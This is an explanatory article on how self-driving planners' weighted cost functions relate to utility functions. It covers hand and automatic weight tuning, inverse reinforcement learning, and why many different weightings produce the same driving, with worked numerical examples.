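# Cost weights in self-driving motion planners read as a utility function

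## What is a planner's cost function, and what is a utility function?

A self-driving car's motion planner is software that uses the car's picture of the road to plan a trajectory for the next few seconds, which is a path with a speed at each point along it. Many planners measure each possible trajectory for penalties such as delay, discomfort and closeness to other road users. They multiply each measurement by a factor, add up the results, and choose the trajectory with the lowest total. Each measurement is a cost term, each factor is a weight, and the weighted sum is the planner's cost function.

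A cost function with its sign reversed looks much like the utility function used in economics and decision theory, which gives higher numbers to outcomes that a person or an organisation prefers. The weights can therefore be read as a statement of values, in which a certain distance from a cyclist is worth a certain number of seconds of the passenger's time. Engineers who adjust the weights until the car drives well may instead treat them as calibration settings, like the gain on an amplifier. The right setting is whatever makes the whole system perform well, and it means nothing outside that system. If a weight reflects a value judgement, it should stay the same when somebody improves the software around it, whereas a calibration setting may well have to change.

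### One planning cycle

The cycle begins with perception. According to Autoware's *Planning component design*, the planner in this open-source driving system receives a map with lanes and traffic rules, the pedestrians and vehicles that the sensors have detected, the state of each traffic light, and the car's own position, speed and acceleration. A prediction step adds where the other road users are likely to go. *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes a planner for Baidu's Apollo driving platform that represents each moving obstacle by its own predicted trajectory.

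Next the planner needs trajectories to compare. One method is to generate a finite set of candidates, each a possible path with a speed profile. *QuAD* (Biswas, Casas and colleagues, 2024), a planner from the company Waabi, generates candidates that start from the car's current state and run five seconds ahead, including lane following, lane changes, small swerves around obstacles and hard braking. The alternative is numerical optimisation, in which a solver keeps adjusting a trajectory until no small change lowers the cost. Apollo's planner combines the two. When it plans the path, it lays rows of points across the road for at least eight seconds or 200 metres ahead, joins them with smooth curves and searches the resulting network for the lowest-cost route. This rough route determines, for example, which side of a parked van to pass, and a solver then smooths the path within the remaining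 corridor. The rough search has to come first because passing on the left and passing on the right can both be local optima, and a solver that makes only small improvements cannot get from one to the other.

Hard constraints rule out any trajectory that breaks them, whatever its cost. Elsner (2018), in *Optimizing Passenger Comfort in Cost Functions for Trajectory Planning*, formulates the general problem as minimising a cost subject to such constraints. The trajectory must obey the vehicle's physics, keep out of occupied space, start where the car is and end in an acceptable region. The engineer can add speed limits and other traffic rules. Fan and colleagues treat traffic regulations as hard constraints, but treat decisions to yield, overtake or edge around an obstacle as negotiable.

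In practice, constraints and costs are not always cleanly separated. Apollo's path search uses a cost term for obstacles instead of a separate rule against hitting them. The term is zero beyond a certain distance, rises as the gap shrinks, and jumps to a large value once the gap is smaller than a safety buffer. Fan and colleagues say the large value helps detect infeasible paths. A number chosen for that purpose need not be anyone's estimate of how bad a collision is.

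The planner then scores whatever remains. For a trajectory with cost terms c₁ to cₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the score is

J = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

and the trajectory with the lowest J goes to the controller, which turns it into steering, throttle and braking.

The car drives only the start of this trajectory before replacing it. Autoware's trajectories usually last ten seconds, and the node described in Autoware's *Trajectory Selector* runs every 100 milliseconds, so at those settings the car would execute about a hundredth of each plan. Engineers call this receding-horizon planning, or model predictive control (MPC) when each plan comes from optimising a prediction of the car's own motion. This affects how one reads the weights, because the cost function ranks plans, while passengers and cyclists experience the closed-loop behaviour, which is what the car does over time as it keeps replanning.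 The two can differ sharply. For example, if the lowest-cost plan is always to overtake in two seconds' time, the car will never overtake, even though every plan includes overtaking.

### The usual cost terms and their units

Elsner compares published cost functions in the notation of CommonRoad, a set of motion-planning benchmarks with a library of cost terms. Autoware's trajectory ranker scores candidates with six built-in metrics, four of which have counterparts in the CommonRoad library. The units below follow from the quantities being measured.

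| What the term measures | Autoware's ranker | CommonRoad cost term | Unit of the CommonRoad term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | distance travelled (m) | time at which the trajectory ends | s |
| Jerk | longitudinal jerk (m/s³) | squared jerk, integrated over time | m²/s⁵ |
| Clearance | time to collision (s) | highest closeness value among the obstacles, integrated over time | depends on the measure of closeness |
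| Lane offset | deviation from the preferred lane (m) | squared distance from the lane centre, integrated over time | m²·s |
| Speed limit | no metric; a maximum speed (m/s) enters the planner as an input | squared gap between desired and actual speed, integrated over time | m²/s |

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and passengers feel it as a lurch. Autoware's *EPDMS metrics*, a scheme for grading planned trajectories, sets comfort limits of 8.37 m/s³ for jerk, 2.40 m/s² for speeding up and 4.05 m/s² for braking.

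A term in seconds cannot be added directly to squared jerk integrated over time, which is in m²/s⁵. Each weight therefore needs a unit that converts its term to the unit of the total cost. If the cost is in seconds, the weight on integrated squared jerk is in s⁶/m². The number alone is uninformative without its unit, so an engineer who starts measuring jerk in feet instead of metres must divide its weight by about 10.8 to keep the car's driving the same. Autoware's ranker avoids this problem by normalising each metric, using a maximum expected value set as a parameter. The weights then multiply dimensionless numbers, but the effect of each weight now depends on the maximum that somebody entered.

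Cost weights are easy to misread. Elsner's review presents a motorway planner from 2010 with a weight of 50 on the error in the gap to the vehicle ahead, 30 on braking distance, 20 on nearness to obstacles and 10 on acceleration. The ratio of 50 to 10 does not mean that progress counts five times as much as comfort, because the squared gap error is in m² and the squared acceleration is in m²/s⁴, each integrated over time. Elsner's version also squares quantities for which the original planner used piecewise-linear functions, and the same weights produce different trade-offs when the terms have a different shape.

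Some terms don't measure anything a passenger would recognise as good or bad. Another planner in the review, built on a converted golf car, includes a "consistency" cost that penalises switching to a different trajectory from one cycle to the next. Autoware's ranker has a metric for steering consistency. It also multiplies its metrics by factors that decay with time, so the near future counts for more than the end of the plan.

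### A car behind a cyclist

In an invented example, a car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road, and its planner has three candidate trajectories: stay behind, pass with a wide gap, or pass with a tight one. Each has a score, in arbitrary points, for delay, discomfort and closeness to the cyclist. The weights are 1 on delay, 1 on discomfort and 2 on closeness.

| Candidate | Delay | Discomfort | Closeness | Cost J |
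|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 6 | 1 | 0 | 6 + 1 + 2×0 = 7 |
| Wide pass | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 + 3 + 2×1 = 6 |
| Tight pass | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 + 1 + 2×4 = 9 |

The wide pass has the lowest cost, so the car passes wide, as it would under many other weightings. A hard constraint can change the result even if the weights stay the same. If the wide pass crosses a solid centre line and the planner forbids that, the planner excludes it before scoring. The car then follows, because following has a cost of 7 and the other remaining option has a cost of 9.

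Read literally, a weight of 2 on closeness means that one point of closeness is as bad as two points of delay. Economists call such a ratio an exchange rate, or marginal rate of substitution. It is how much of one thing a chooser would give up for a unit of another. The weights alone don't establish whether anyone or anything would actually trade at that rate.

### Explicit cost functions in 2026

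Planners like Apollo's date from a period when engineers wrote every step from map to trajectory by hand. Neural networks have since replaced much of that work, though which parts they replace varies by system. QuAD keeps the weighted sum and changes only how the weights are set. Biswas and colleagues train them so that an expert driver's trajectory has a lower cost than the alternatives.

*Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025), from the driverless taxi company Waymo, describes a generative model that produces trajectories and a separate onboard layer that verifies them. Waymo (2026) calls this layer an AI-based safety system that monitors every trajectory the driving software proposes. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's head of onboard software, gave the reason that even the best models hallucinate and that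 relying on a single end-to-end network, from sensors to driving commands, brings risks. NVIDIA also pairs its Alpamayo driving model with independent safety checks, according to its *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. A layer that only passes or rejects trajectories acts as a hard constraint, so it needs no exchange rate between delay and closeness. The trade between them can happen inside the generating network, without a weight for it in a configuration file.

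Research has also returned to scoring, now as a step after a learned generator. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) defines scoring-based planning much as an Apollo engineer would: take a fixed vocabulary of trajectories, score each one, and drive the highest. *CLOVER* (2026) has one network propose candidates and another predict how each would do on a benchmark's separate metrics. A fixed rule from the benchmark then combines the predictions into one number, which is used to select the best candidate. *PlanWAM* (2026) trains its scorer on simulator results for collisions, staying on the drivable area, time to collision, progress, driving direction and comfort, rather than on the obvious proxy, distance from what a human driver did. *DriveTTO* (2026) adds extra proposals to those of an existing planner without changing the planner's network. Its single-scorer version improved all six planners tested,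 on both benchmark sets. This is evidence, from benchmarks rather than roads, that a good selector adds something to a learned generator. These designs complicate what the weights mean, because a combining rule taken from a benchmark reflects the judgement of the benchmark's makers, not of whoever built the car.

Autoware is moving the same way, but more slowly than its diagrams suggest. Version 2.0, which the Autoware Foundation's *News* dates to 2 November 2026, has a generator-selector design: any number of planners propose trajectories, a safety gate removes the unacceptable ones, and a ranker scores the rest. According to Autoware's *Architecture 2.0*, however, release 2.0.0 still uses the hand-written planner by default, runs only one generator at a time, and does not yet launch the selector. If a user switches to the learned planner, the software uses that planner's first candidate,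 after some post-processing and a validity check. Weighted quality metrics are optional even in the finished selector. In Autoware's *Detailed architectural interface*, the ranker scores each candidate by its safety risk level and by which planner produced it, and metrics such as jerk or progress are plugins. The explicit cost function is therefore still in use, but in many current designs it is one of several components that determine where the car goes.

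### Preference and utility

Decision theory defines utility in terms of preference. A chooser prefers A to B if it would take A when offered both and is not indifferent between them. An ordinal utility function assigns numbers to options so that A gets a higher number than B exactly when the chooser prefers A. In the cyclist example, the negative of the cost is such a function for a chooser who likes the wide pass best and the tight pass least, with values of −6 for the wide pass, −7 for following and −9 for the tight pass. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 would work equally well, and so would 1/J, because the sizes of the gaps between ordinal utilities carry no information.

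The gaps between utility values begin to matter once the chooser faces risk. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that a chooser whose preferences among gambles satisfy a few consistency axioms behaves as if it ranked gambles by the expected value of some utility function. Multiplying this function by a positive number and adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, preserves the ranking, but any other change alters how it ranks some gambles.

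Suppose the car can pull out without knowing whether an oncoming van will leave it room, with a 60% chance of ending in the wide pass and a 40% chance of ending in the tight one. If the utility function is −J, the expected utility of pulling out is 0.6 × (−6) + 0.4 × (−9) = −7.2, which is worse than the −7 of following, so the car should stay behind. If it is 1/J, the expected utility of pulling out is 0.6/6 + 0.4/9 ≈ 0.144, which is better than the 1/7 ≈ 0.143 of following, so the car should pull out. Both functions rank the three certain options identically, so a planner that only compares single predicted trajectories gives no reason to choose one over the other. Calling its cost function a utility function in the von Neumann-Morgenstern sense implies that the function's expected values rank gambles correctly, as well as that it ranks the candidates.

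A cost function also has the form economists call additive multi-attribute utility, in which the utility of an outcome is a weighted sum of separate functions, one for each attribute. Preferences fit this form only if the chooser's trade-off between any two attributes does not depend on the others. Suppose someone would accept a longer delay to avoid a hard brake when a cyclist is near than when the road is empty. No weighted sum of separate delay, discomfort and closeness terms can represent that preference. When outcomes are uncertain, an additive form also requires that the chooser care only about the odds for each attribute separately, and not about which bad results tend to occur together.

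Different fields have different names for a number that grades a whole trajectory. As Knox, Allievi and colleagues explain in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), it is a utility in utility theory, a return in reinforcement learning (where it is the sum of the rewards at each step) and a cost in planning and control, where the aim is to minimise it. *Merit Based Motion Planning* uses the term "merit function", and "utility" there is one component of merit, alongside safety and comfort. Knox and colleagues regard designing reward functions and designing cost functions as equivalent problems. Mathematically they are, since an optimiser needs only a number for each trajectory, but this equivalence doesn't establish whose preferences, if anyone's, the number represents.

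### Three ways to read the weights as utility

The claim that a planner's cost function is a utility function can mean several things, and different evidence bears on each.

On the literal reading, the planner's utility function is the cost function J in the code, with its sign reversed. This can be tested by checking in the code whether J determines which trajectory the planner chooses. If a safety gate removes candidates before scoring, or a validator overrules the winner, J is at most part of what determines the choice. The utility of an outcome also shouldn't depend on which alternatives are available. The documentation of Autoware's ranker lists a step that normalises across the candidates, and if adding candidates changes a trajectory's score, that score is not a utility in this sense. The literal reading also implies some odd preferences. For example, a planner that penalises lane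 changes would value staying in its lane for its own sake. Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and judged that in 13 of them the reward encouraged a manner of driving, such as keeping to the lane centre or not changing lanes, when it should have measured results. They point out that a penalty on lane changes would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

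The as-if reading holds that the car behaves as though it maximised some utility function, whatever its software contains, so it can apply to a purely learned planner as well as to a weighted sum. The evidence for it is closed-loop behaviour across many situations. The car's choices should be consistent with one another, and one function fitted to some of them should predict the rest. The second requirement is harder to meet. A single wide pass around a cyclist is compatible with infinitely many utility functions, including one that values only wide passes.

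On the designer reading, the weights record the preferences of the engineers or of the people they serve. Some documentation fits this reading. Autoware describes developers using plugins to "inject preferences" into its selector, and gives the timing of a lane change as an example of something drivers reasonably disagree about. Knox and colleagues argue that the function should conform to the interests of many stakeholders, including passengers, manufacturers, nearby cyclists and regulators, whose preferences may vary by region. But they found no research on how to measure whether a given function does this.

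Code and driving logs are not enough to test the designer reading, because it depends on how the engineers chose the weights. Suppose the weight of 2 on closeness began as a 1, and an engineer doubled it because the car's estimate of the cyclist's position jittered and the gaps came out smaller than planned. The literal reading still holds, since the planner minimises the new sum as it did the old one. The as-if reading needs only the behaviour. But the engineer's view of how much a cyclist's safety is worth never changed, so anyone who read the 2 as a record of that view would be wrong by a factor of two.

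## How do engineers set the weights?

Real engineers work much like the imaginary one who doubled the weight on closeness. They run the planner, watch how the car drives, change a weight and run it again. Automatic methods repeat this loop using a computed score instead of an engineer's judgment.

### Tuning by hand

Baidu engineers Fan, Xia and colleagues (2018) describe manual tuning in *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, which proposes an automatic replacement. Engineers traditionally start with simple scenarios and work up to complicated ones. When the car drives badly in a new scenario, they adjust the weights again and sometimes add parameters. They test in simulation and on the road.

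Engineers spend most of their tuning time on testing. According to Fan and colleagues, they need thousands of driving scenarios or more to judge a single set of weights. One cost function has to serve city streets, motorways and crowded areas, so a change that fixes one scenario can make another fail. Suppose a car waits too long behind a parked van. The engineer can lower the weight on closeness to obstacles until the car pulls out, but the same weight affects how the car passes cyclists, so the cyclist scenarios have to be rerun too. Cost terms that rise and fall together (collinear terms) can also make the tuned planner unstable.

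Apollo's *How to Tune Control Parameters* gives a step-by-step procedure for setting weights. It covers the controller that steers the car along a planned trajectory, not the planner, but this controller also minimises a weighted sum. The terms are the squares of four quantities: the car's sideways distance from the trajectory, its heading error, and the rate at which each of these changes. The engineer sets all four weights to zero, raises the weight on heading error until that error is as small as possible, and then does the same for sideways distance. In the example for a Lincoln MKZ saloon, the final weights are 1.0 on heading error, 0.05 on sideways distance, and zero on both rates.

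Every weight starts at zero, and the basic procedure raises only two of them. This explains these numbers better than reading them as exchange rates, which would imply that a heading error of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) is as bad as being 45 cm off the trajectory, and that the speed at which the car drifts sideways doesn't matter. For a different type of vehicle, the engineer enters its mass, wheelbase and tyre data and repeats the procedure.

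In the guide, engineers tune the speed controller in almost the same way as the steering weights. They set its gains to zero, raise one until the car responds quickly to a change in target speed, and raise another to reduce the remaining error. The speed controller has no cost function, so nobody would read its gains as preferences. The similarity in method is good evidence that the steering weights are calibration settings too. It is weaker evidence about a planner's weight on closeness to a cyclist, because that is something people care about.

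### Why a particular weighting is hard to justify

Tuning the weights by hand gets harder as the cost function gains terms. Gu, Dolan and Lee (2016), in *Runtime-Bounded Tunable Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, cite an earlier planner with thirteen cost terms. Trying five values for each of thirteen weights would take about 1.2 billion combinations, so engineers must judge which weight to change. Gu and colleagues argue that this judgement fails when there are many terms, because the sum has no physical meaning that would help an engineer predict the effect of a change.

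They also say that a particular weighting is hard to justify, especially when somebody wants to know what it means or wants one concern to take priority over another. If engineers had derived the weights from preferences, they could justify them by pointing to those preferences, so this difficulty suggests that the weights usually come from somewhere else. The engineers may still know exactly how they want the car to drive but have no way to translate this into thirteen numbers.

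Gu and colleagues' planner compares candidate trajectories on the most important feature first instead of adding all the features together. They illustrate its settings by how the car drives. With one setting, the car stays close to parked cars and brakes late for a crossing pedestrian, while with another it keeps further away and brakes earlier. An engineer can judge this driving without knowing any of the parameters.

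### Imitating a human driver

Automatic tuning needs a number that grades the driving. One way to get it is to compare the planner with a person. Fan and colleagues use a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to a function that would explain it. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a moment from a recording of an expert driver, including the surrounding traffic.
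2. Generate random trajectories that start from the same situation.
3. Score the expert's trajectory and the random ones with the same function.
4. Adjust the function's parameters so that the expert's trajectory scores better than the random ones.

The method compares trajectories only within the same situation, because otherwise it might learn the difference between a motorway and a crowded street instead of the difference between good and bad driving. It also assumes that human driving ranks, on average, near the top of the possible trajectories.

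The training data came from over 1,000 hours of expert driving and included 718 million recorded frames, with 2.8 billion random trajectories for comparison. In more than 3,400 simulated test cases, the tuned function caused no collisions and kept forward jerk within the chosen limit 97.8% of the time. A function trained by a method that didn't compare trajectories situation by situation also caused no collisions but met the jerk limit only 71.2% of the time. Fan and colleagues report no comparison with hand-tuned weights, so the test can't show how much their method improved on hand tuning. By July 2018 they had driven more than 25,000 miles on the road with the tuned function.

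This function is more complicated than a weighted sum because it feeds 21 features through a small neural network, where they can interact, and learns how much each moment of the trajectory should count. No single number in it gives the exchange rate between jerk and distance to an obstacle.

In *Automatic Parameter Tuning of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Wu, Nenchev and Rathgeber (2024) tuned an ordinary weighted sum to imitate a human driver. Their planner, developed at BMW, uses MPC with five weights to keep a car in its lane. A driver drove part of BMW's test track, taking a right-hand bend at about 90 km/h and a tight left-hand bend at about 60 km/h. The researchers then simulated the planner on the same stretch and added up the squared differences between its driving and the driver's. Hand-tuned weights gave a total of 34.9. Three optimisation methods, all starting from those weights, reduced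 it to 29.6, 32.0 and 28.2. The methods reached these similar totals with very different weights. The weight on lane position started at 6.4 times the weight on heading and ended at about 18, 7 and 2.4 times. The study used a single drive and didn't test the weights on another road.

The grading score also has weights, and they can be just as arbitrary. Wu and colleagues gave every kind of deviation a weight of 1, with position in metres and heading in radians. Heading contributed only about 0.03 of the initial total of 34.9, so the optimisers were matching almost nothing but the driver's position. If the researchers had measured heading in degrees, the same heading errors would have contributed about 95, roughly three times as much as position. The researchers probably had no view on which of these weightings was right.

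### Optimising a performance score

Engineers can set the weights without imitating a human driver when they can measure success directly. In *Performance-driven Constrained Optimal Auto-Tuner for MPC*, Gassol Puigjaner, Prajapat and colleagues (2025) tuned the planner of a 1:28-scale racing car to minimise its lap time. The planner's cost function rewards progress and penalises rough control inputs and two kinds of deviation from the track's centre line, but it doesn't directly minimise time.

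The researchers varied the two deviation weights between 0 and 1,000, on a grid of 10,000 combinations, and started with both at 500. After each trial, their method updated a statistical model of how lap time depends on the weights. It then picked another pair that the model predicted would keep the lap time within a limit, to avoid wasting trials on a car that crawls or stops.

On the physical model car, the method finished after about 22 trials on average, with a best lap of 6.49 seconds. Three competing methods used 70 trials each and had best laps of 6.52 to 6.95 seconds. They also broke the lap-time limit an average of five to seven times per run, while the new method broke it once in three runs. The result covers only two weights, and Gassol Puigjaner and colleagues say the memory their method needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

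A racing team cares about staying near the middle of the track only if it makes the car faster, so the right weight on deviation from the middle is whichever gives the fastest lap. The weight is therefore purely a calibration setting. *TurboMPC* (2026) tunes cost weights together with the tyre-friction values in the planner's model of the car. The search adjusts both in the same way until the simulated car performs better, although the friction values estimate a physical quantity and the weights supposedly express a preference. On a real vehicle, the resulting weights gave an average speed 2.44 m/s higher than hand-tuned weights, which had made the car follow its reference too closely and brake at every turn.

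The score can even include something that the planner's cost function leaves out. *Policy Optimization with Differentiable MPC* (2026) gives an example, from controlling an object's orientation rather than driving, in which the score penalises energy use but the controller's cost function has no energy term. Tuning still brought the total score to within 0.1% of the best possible value. Someone who read only the cost function would wrongly conclude that the people who set up the tuning didn't care about energy use. In the paper's driving example, tuning reduced the cost of steering along a curving track by 35%.

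*Parameter Tuning Under Uncertain Road Perception in Driver Assistance Systems* (Greiser, Rathgeber and colleagues, 2025) uses two separate sets of weights. The first defines the desired driving, measured against the true centre of the lane. The planner uses the second, and receives only a noisy camera-based estimate of the lane's position. An optimiser searches for the planner weights that produce the best driving according to the first set.

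Greiser and colleagues, from BMW and two German universities, used 927 seconds of recorded driving at 40 to 100 km/h and kept 132 seconds of it for testing. They tried ten sets of desired weights, generated partly at random. In simulation on the test data, the optimised weights reduced the cost by an average of 4.1% compared with using the desired weights directly. The largest reduction was 15.3%, but in three of the ten cases the cost rose by about 1%. The researchers say it is unclear whether people in the car would notice the difference.

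Optimisation brought a modest improvement but changed the weights a great deal. In one set, the desired weight on heading error was 5,140 and the optimised weight was about 0.002, yet the cost on the test data fell by 5.8%. The desired weights define what counts as good driving, so they can be read as preferences, at least in principle. The planner uses the optimised weights, which can't be read that way because the optimiser selected them only for their results.

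A tuner that scores only what the car did gets little information about collisions and near misses, because they are rare. *HPTune* (2026) also scores predicted actions that the car didn't carry out. It reports a navigation success rate at least 8.3% higher than that of other methods.

### Changing the weights while driving

A single set of weights is a compromise between situations, so some engineers let the weights change during driving. The simplest approach uses rules. For example, the planner in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) switches between weight sets depending on whether it detects a situation for overtaking, following or stopping. The review *Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Ground Vehicles* (2026) describes controllers whose weights depend on speed, road curvature or the output of a neural network.

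Zarrouki, Spanakakis and Betz (2024), in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning driven Weights-varying Model Predictive Control*, built a catalogue of 26 weight sets for a simulated Volkswagen T7 that follows a racing line. Each set offers a different compromise between errors in position and errors in speed. A neural network then learned, by trial and error, to pick a set every 1.6 seconds after looking about three seconds ahead. It came to use one group of sets on straights and another in bends. This produced a better combination of position and speed errors than any single set in the catalogue, including on a Las Vegas track the network had not trained on.

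The network needed a reward for good driving. An agent rewarded only for small position errors can stand still, so the researchers designed a reward that peaks when the errors in position and speed are both zero. The weights were now set automatically, but somebody still had to choose the parameters of the reward function.

In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via MPC Solver-Gradient Guidance for Weights-varying MPC*, Zarrouki, Thobani and colleagues (2026) replace the catalogue with a network that sets seven weights every 0.02 seconds, or 6,750 times in a 135-second simulated run. They grade the driving with a separate score, which has fixed weights and covers speed error, position error, jerk and steering rate. On the Monza track, fixed weights from a human expert scored −993.5, where zero is perfect. The researchers' improved version of an existing type of learned policy scored −81.9,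 and each of their four new methods improved on that by at least 54%. These numbers probably exaggerate the difference in driving quality, because the networks trained on this score or a close approximation to it, the expert may have tuned for something else, and the penalty grows exponentially once jerk or steering rate passes a limit.

On the literal reading, this car gets a new utility function fifty times a second. A defender of that reading could reply that preferences depend on circumstances, and that a driver might reasonably care more about position in a bend than on a straight. But the separate score already explains why the weights change, and it stays the same throughout the lap, so if anything in this system expresses a stable preference, it is the score.

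### Does approving the driving reveal a preference?

In all these methods, a weight is judged by the driving it produces. Researchers sometimes restrict the weights themselves, mostly for technical reasons. Greiser and colleagues kept theirs between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁸ for numerical stability, and the 2026 racing study took its limits from earlier tuning with fixed weights. One exception is *PlannerForge* (2026), in which a user can ask a language model for a "Safety-Conservative" planner and the model changes the weights to match. Even then, the user only states a preference about driving, and the software sets the numbers.

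One could object that people's preferences are elicited in the same way. Few commuters could say what ten minutes of their time is worth, but an economist can estimate it from whether they pay to use a toll road. An engineer who accepts one drive and rejects another is also choosing, and on this view the final weights summarise those choices. Fan and colleagues' method similarly treats what expert drivers did as evidence of what a good cost function should favour.

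Tuning does reveal preferences, as the objection says, but they are preferences about driving. Unlike a commuter who pays a toll and gets the faster road, an engineer who raises a weight gets a result that depends on the planner, the predictions and the sensors together. The BMW experiment, which used separate desired and planner weights, shows how much the two can differ. In the set described above, the desired weights gave heading a substantial value, but an observer who saw only the optimised weights would infer that heading hardly mattered.

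The toll-road method also needs choices that limit the exchange rate from both sides. If a commuter pays £3 to save ten minutes but refuses to pay £5, the commuter values those ten minutes at between £3 and £5. An engineer who stops adjusting the weights once the car passes its tests has shown only that the driving is acceptable. The manual loop that Fan and colleagues describe doesn't require anyone to find the engineer's exchange rate, which would mean asking whether the engineer would give a cyclist ten centimetres less space to save two seconds, then changing the offer until the answer changed.

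Imitation learning draws on far more choices, but it can't easily separate a driver's preferences from habits and mistakes. In Wu and colleagues' study, the driver was up to 45 cm from the lane centre in the tight bend. They attribute this corner-cutting to comfort, but a recording of one drive can't rule out that the driver misjudged the bend. The tuned planners stayed much closer to the centre there, so even if comfort was the reason, their weights didn't reproduce the driver's trade-off.

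Zarrouki and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that if the parameters of their controller's prediction model change, the weights have to change too. Anyone inferring a preference from a planner's weights therefore needs to know which software the engineers used to tune them.

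## Why do many different weightings produce the same driving?

Even an observer who knows which software the engineers used and has perfect recordings of the driving usually can't work out the weights. In the BMW test-track study, very different weights matched the human driver about equally well. Some differences between weightings are as harmless as the choice between metres and feet, but others affect the driving only when the road changes.

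### Multiplying every weight by the same number

Multiplying all the weights by a positive number k changes the cost of each trajectory from J to kJ. The ranking of trajectories stays the same, so the planner makes the same choice. In the cyclist example, the weights (1, 1, 2) on delay, discomfort and closeness produce the same driving as (50, 50, 100). Only the ratios between weights matter, and n weights have at most n − 1 independent ratios.

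Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number preserves the driving only if the engineer also scales every cost threshold the planner uses. If the planner rejects any trajectory with a cost above 100, or if its solver stops once an improvement falls below 0.01, then multiplying only the weights by 50 can change the driving.

Multiplying every trajectory's score by the same positive number doesn't change which trajectory wins, though this is easy to overlook. In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) at Delft University of Technology score each trajectory by how well it suits a policymaker, a driver and a cyclist. They add the weighted scores and multiply the sum by a balance factor, which is 1 when the three people have equal weights and falls to 0 when any of them has no weight. They suggest that designers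 may need to adjust this factor when new weights fail to change the decision. But for any given weights, the factor is the same for every trajectory, so adjusting it can't change which one wins unless it becomes 0, which makes all the scores equal.

### Choosing from a finite list

A planner that compares a finite list of candidates leaves much more freedom. Suppose the weight on delay in the cyclist example stays at 1, the weight on discomfort is c and the weight on closeness is p. The candidates then cost:

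- follow: 6 + c
- wide pass: 1 + 3c + p
- tight pass: c + 4p

The wide pass beats following when 1 + 3c + p < 6 + c, which simplifies to 2c + p < 5. It beats the tight pass when 1 + 3c + p < c + 4p, which simplifies to 1 + 2c < 3p. The car passes wide whenever both conditions hold, and very different weights can satisfy them.

| Weights (delay, discomfort, closeness) | Follow | Wide pass | Tight pass | p/c |
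|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1, 4) | 6.1 | 5.3 | 16.1 | 40 |
| (1, 1, 2) | 7 | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| (1, 1.5, 1.6) | 7.5 | 7.1 | 7.9 | 1.07 |

If the weights are read as exchange rates, those in the top row make a point of closeness 40 times as bad as a point of discomfort, and those in the bottom row make the two almost equally bad. Yet the car behaves exactly the same way behind this cyclist with either set of weights.

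On a chart of p against c, the weights that produce the wide pass fill a triangle with corners at c = 0, p = 1/3; c = 0, p = 5; and c = 1.75, p = 1.5. If the delay weight can vary too, the triangle becomes a cone with its tip at zero. The weights that produce a given trajectory form a cone with any number of cost terms. Write w for the list of weights and f(A) for the list of cost terms of trajectory A. A is optimal when w·(f(A) − f(B)) ≤ 0 for every other candidate B. Each of these conditions limits the weights to one side of a flat boundary through zero, and the weights that meet all of them form a convex cone. So if two weightings both make A optimal, any weighted average of them does too.

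If c is fixed at 1, the planner makes the wide pass for any value of p between 1 and 3. An engineer who sets p to 2 therefore has no reason, based on this driving, to prefer 2 to 1.3 or 2.7.

*Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2019) defines an equivalence region as a set of weights that share the same optimal path. In the paper, industrial robots learn how much an operator minds them breaking each site rule, such as a one-way road or an area to avoid. The operator sees only paths and so can't distinguish between weights in the same region, which means the robot only needs to find the right region.

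### Penalties that act as limits

When a planner optimises numerically, it can choose from a continuum of trajectories, so even a small change in the weights may change the result. Suppose the planner minimises w₁x² + w₂(x − 1)², where x is the car's sideways position. The first term pulls x towards 0 and the second pulls it towards 1. The minimum is at x = w₂/(w₁ + w₂), which moves whenever the ratio of the weights changes.

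The insensitivity returns if a cost term has a kink. Let x now be the car's speed in units of 10 km/h. The car would like to do 30 km/h, but the limit past a school is 10 km/h, and the planner minimises

(x − 3)² + w·max(0, x − 1).

The penalty is zero up to the limit and then rises in a straight line. Above the limit, the slope of the total cost is 2(x − 3) + w, which is zero at x = 3 − w/2. A weight of 2 therefore gives a speed of 20 km/h. Once w reaches 4, this formula gives a speed at or below the limit, where the penalty no longer applies, so the minimum stays at x = 1 and the car drives at 10 km/h whether the weight is 4, 40 or 4 million.

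The number 4 is the Lagrange multiplier of the limit. If a hard constraint, x ≤ 1, replaces the penalty, the multiplier is the number λ that makes the slope of (x − 3)² + λ(x − 1) zero at x = 1. So 2(1 − 3) + λ = 0, which gives λ = 4. The multiplier measures how fast the remaining cost would fall if the limit rose slightly above 1. A penalty weight of at least 4 removes any gain from breaking the limit, and raising the weight further doesn't change the solution. Optimisation theorists call such a penalty exact, because it gives the same result as the hard constraint.

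When the weight is in this range, an observer can infer from the driving only that it is at least 4. If the squared penalty w·max(0, x − 1)² replaces the straight-line one, each weight gives a different best speed, x = (3 + w)/(1 + w). This is 14 km/h for a weight of 4 and still slightly above 10 km/h for a weight of 100.

The multiplier depends on the situation. If the car's desired speed is 50 km/h, the multiplier rises to 2(5 − 1) = 8. A weight of 600 still gives a speed of 10 km/h, but a weight of 6 now gives 20 km/h. Engineers who want a penalty to act as a limit in every situation therefore have good reason to choose a weight far larger than they are likely to need. Apollo's large cost for entering an obstacle's safety buffer also acts as a limit, although that cost has a jump at the buffer's edge instead of a kink.

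### Cost terms that rise and fall together

Two cost terms may measure nearly the same thing. If one is a multiple of the other plus a constant, c₂ = a·c₁ + b for every candidate, then

w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ = (w₁ + a·w₂)c₁ + w₂b.

The final part is the same for all candidates, so only the combined weight w₁ + a·w₂ matters. With a = 1, the weights (1, 3), (3, 1) and (0, 4) produce the same driving. So does (5, −1), although it appears to reward something the other weightings penalise.

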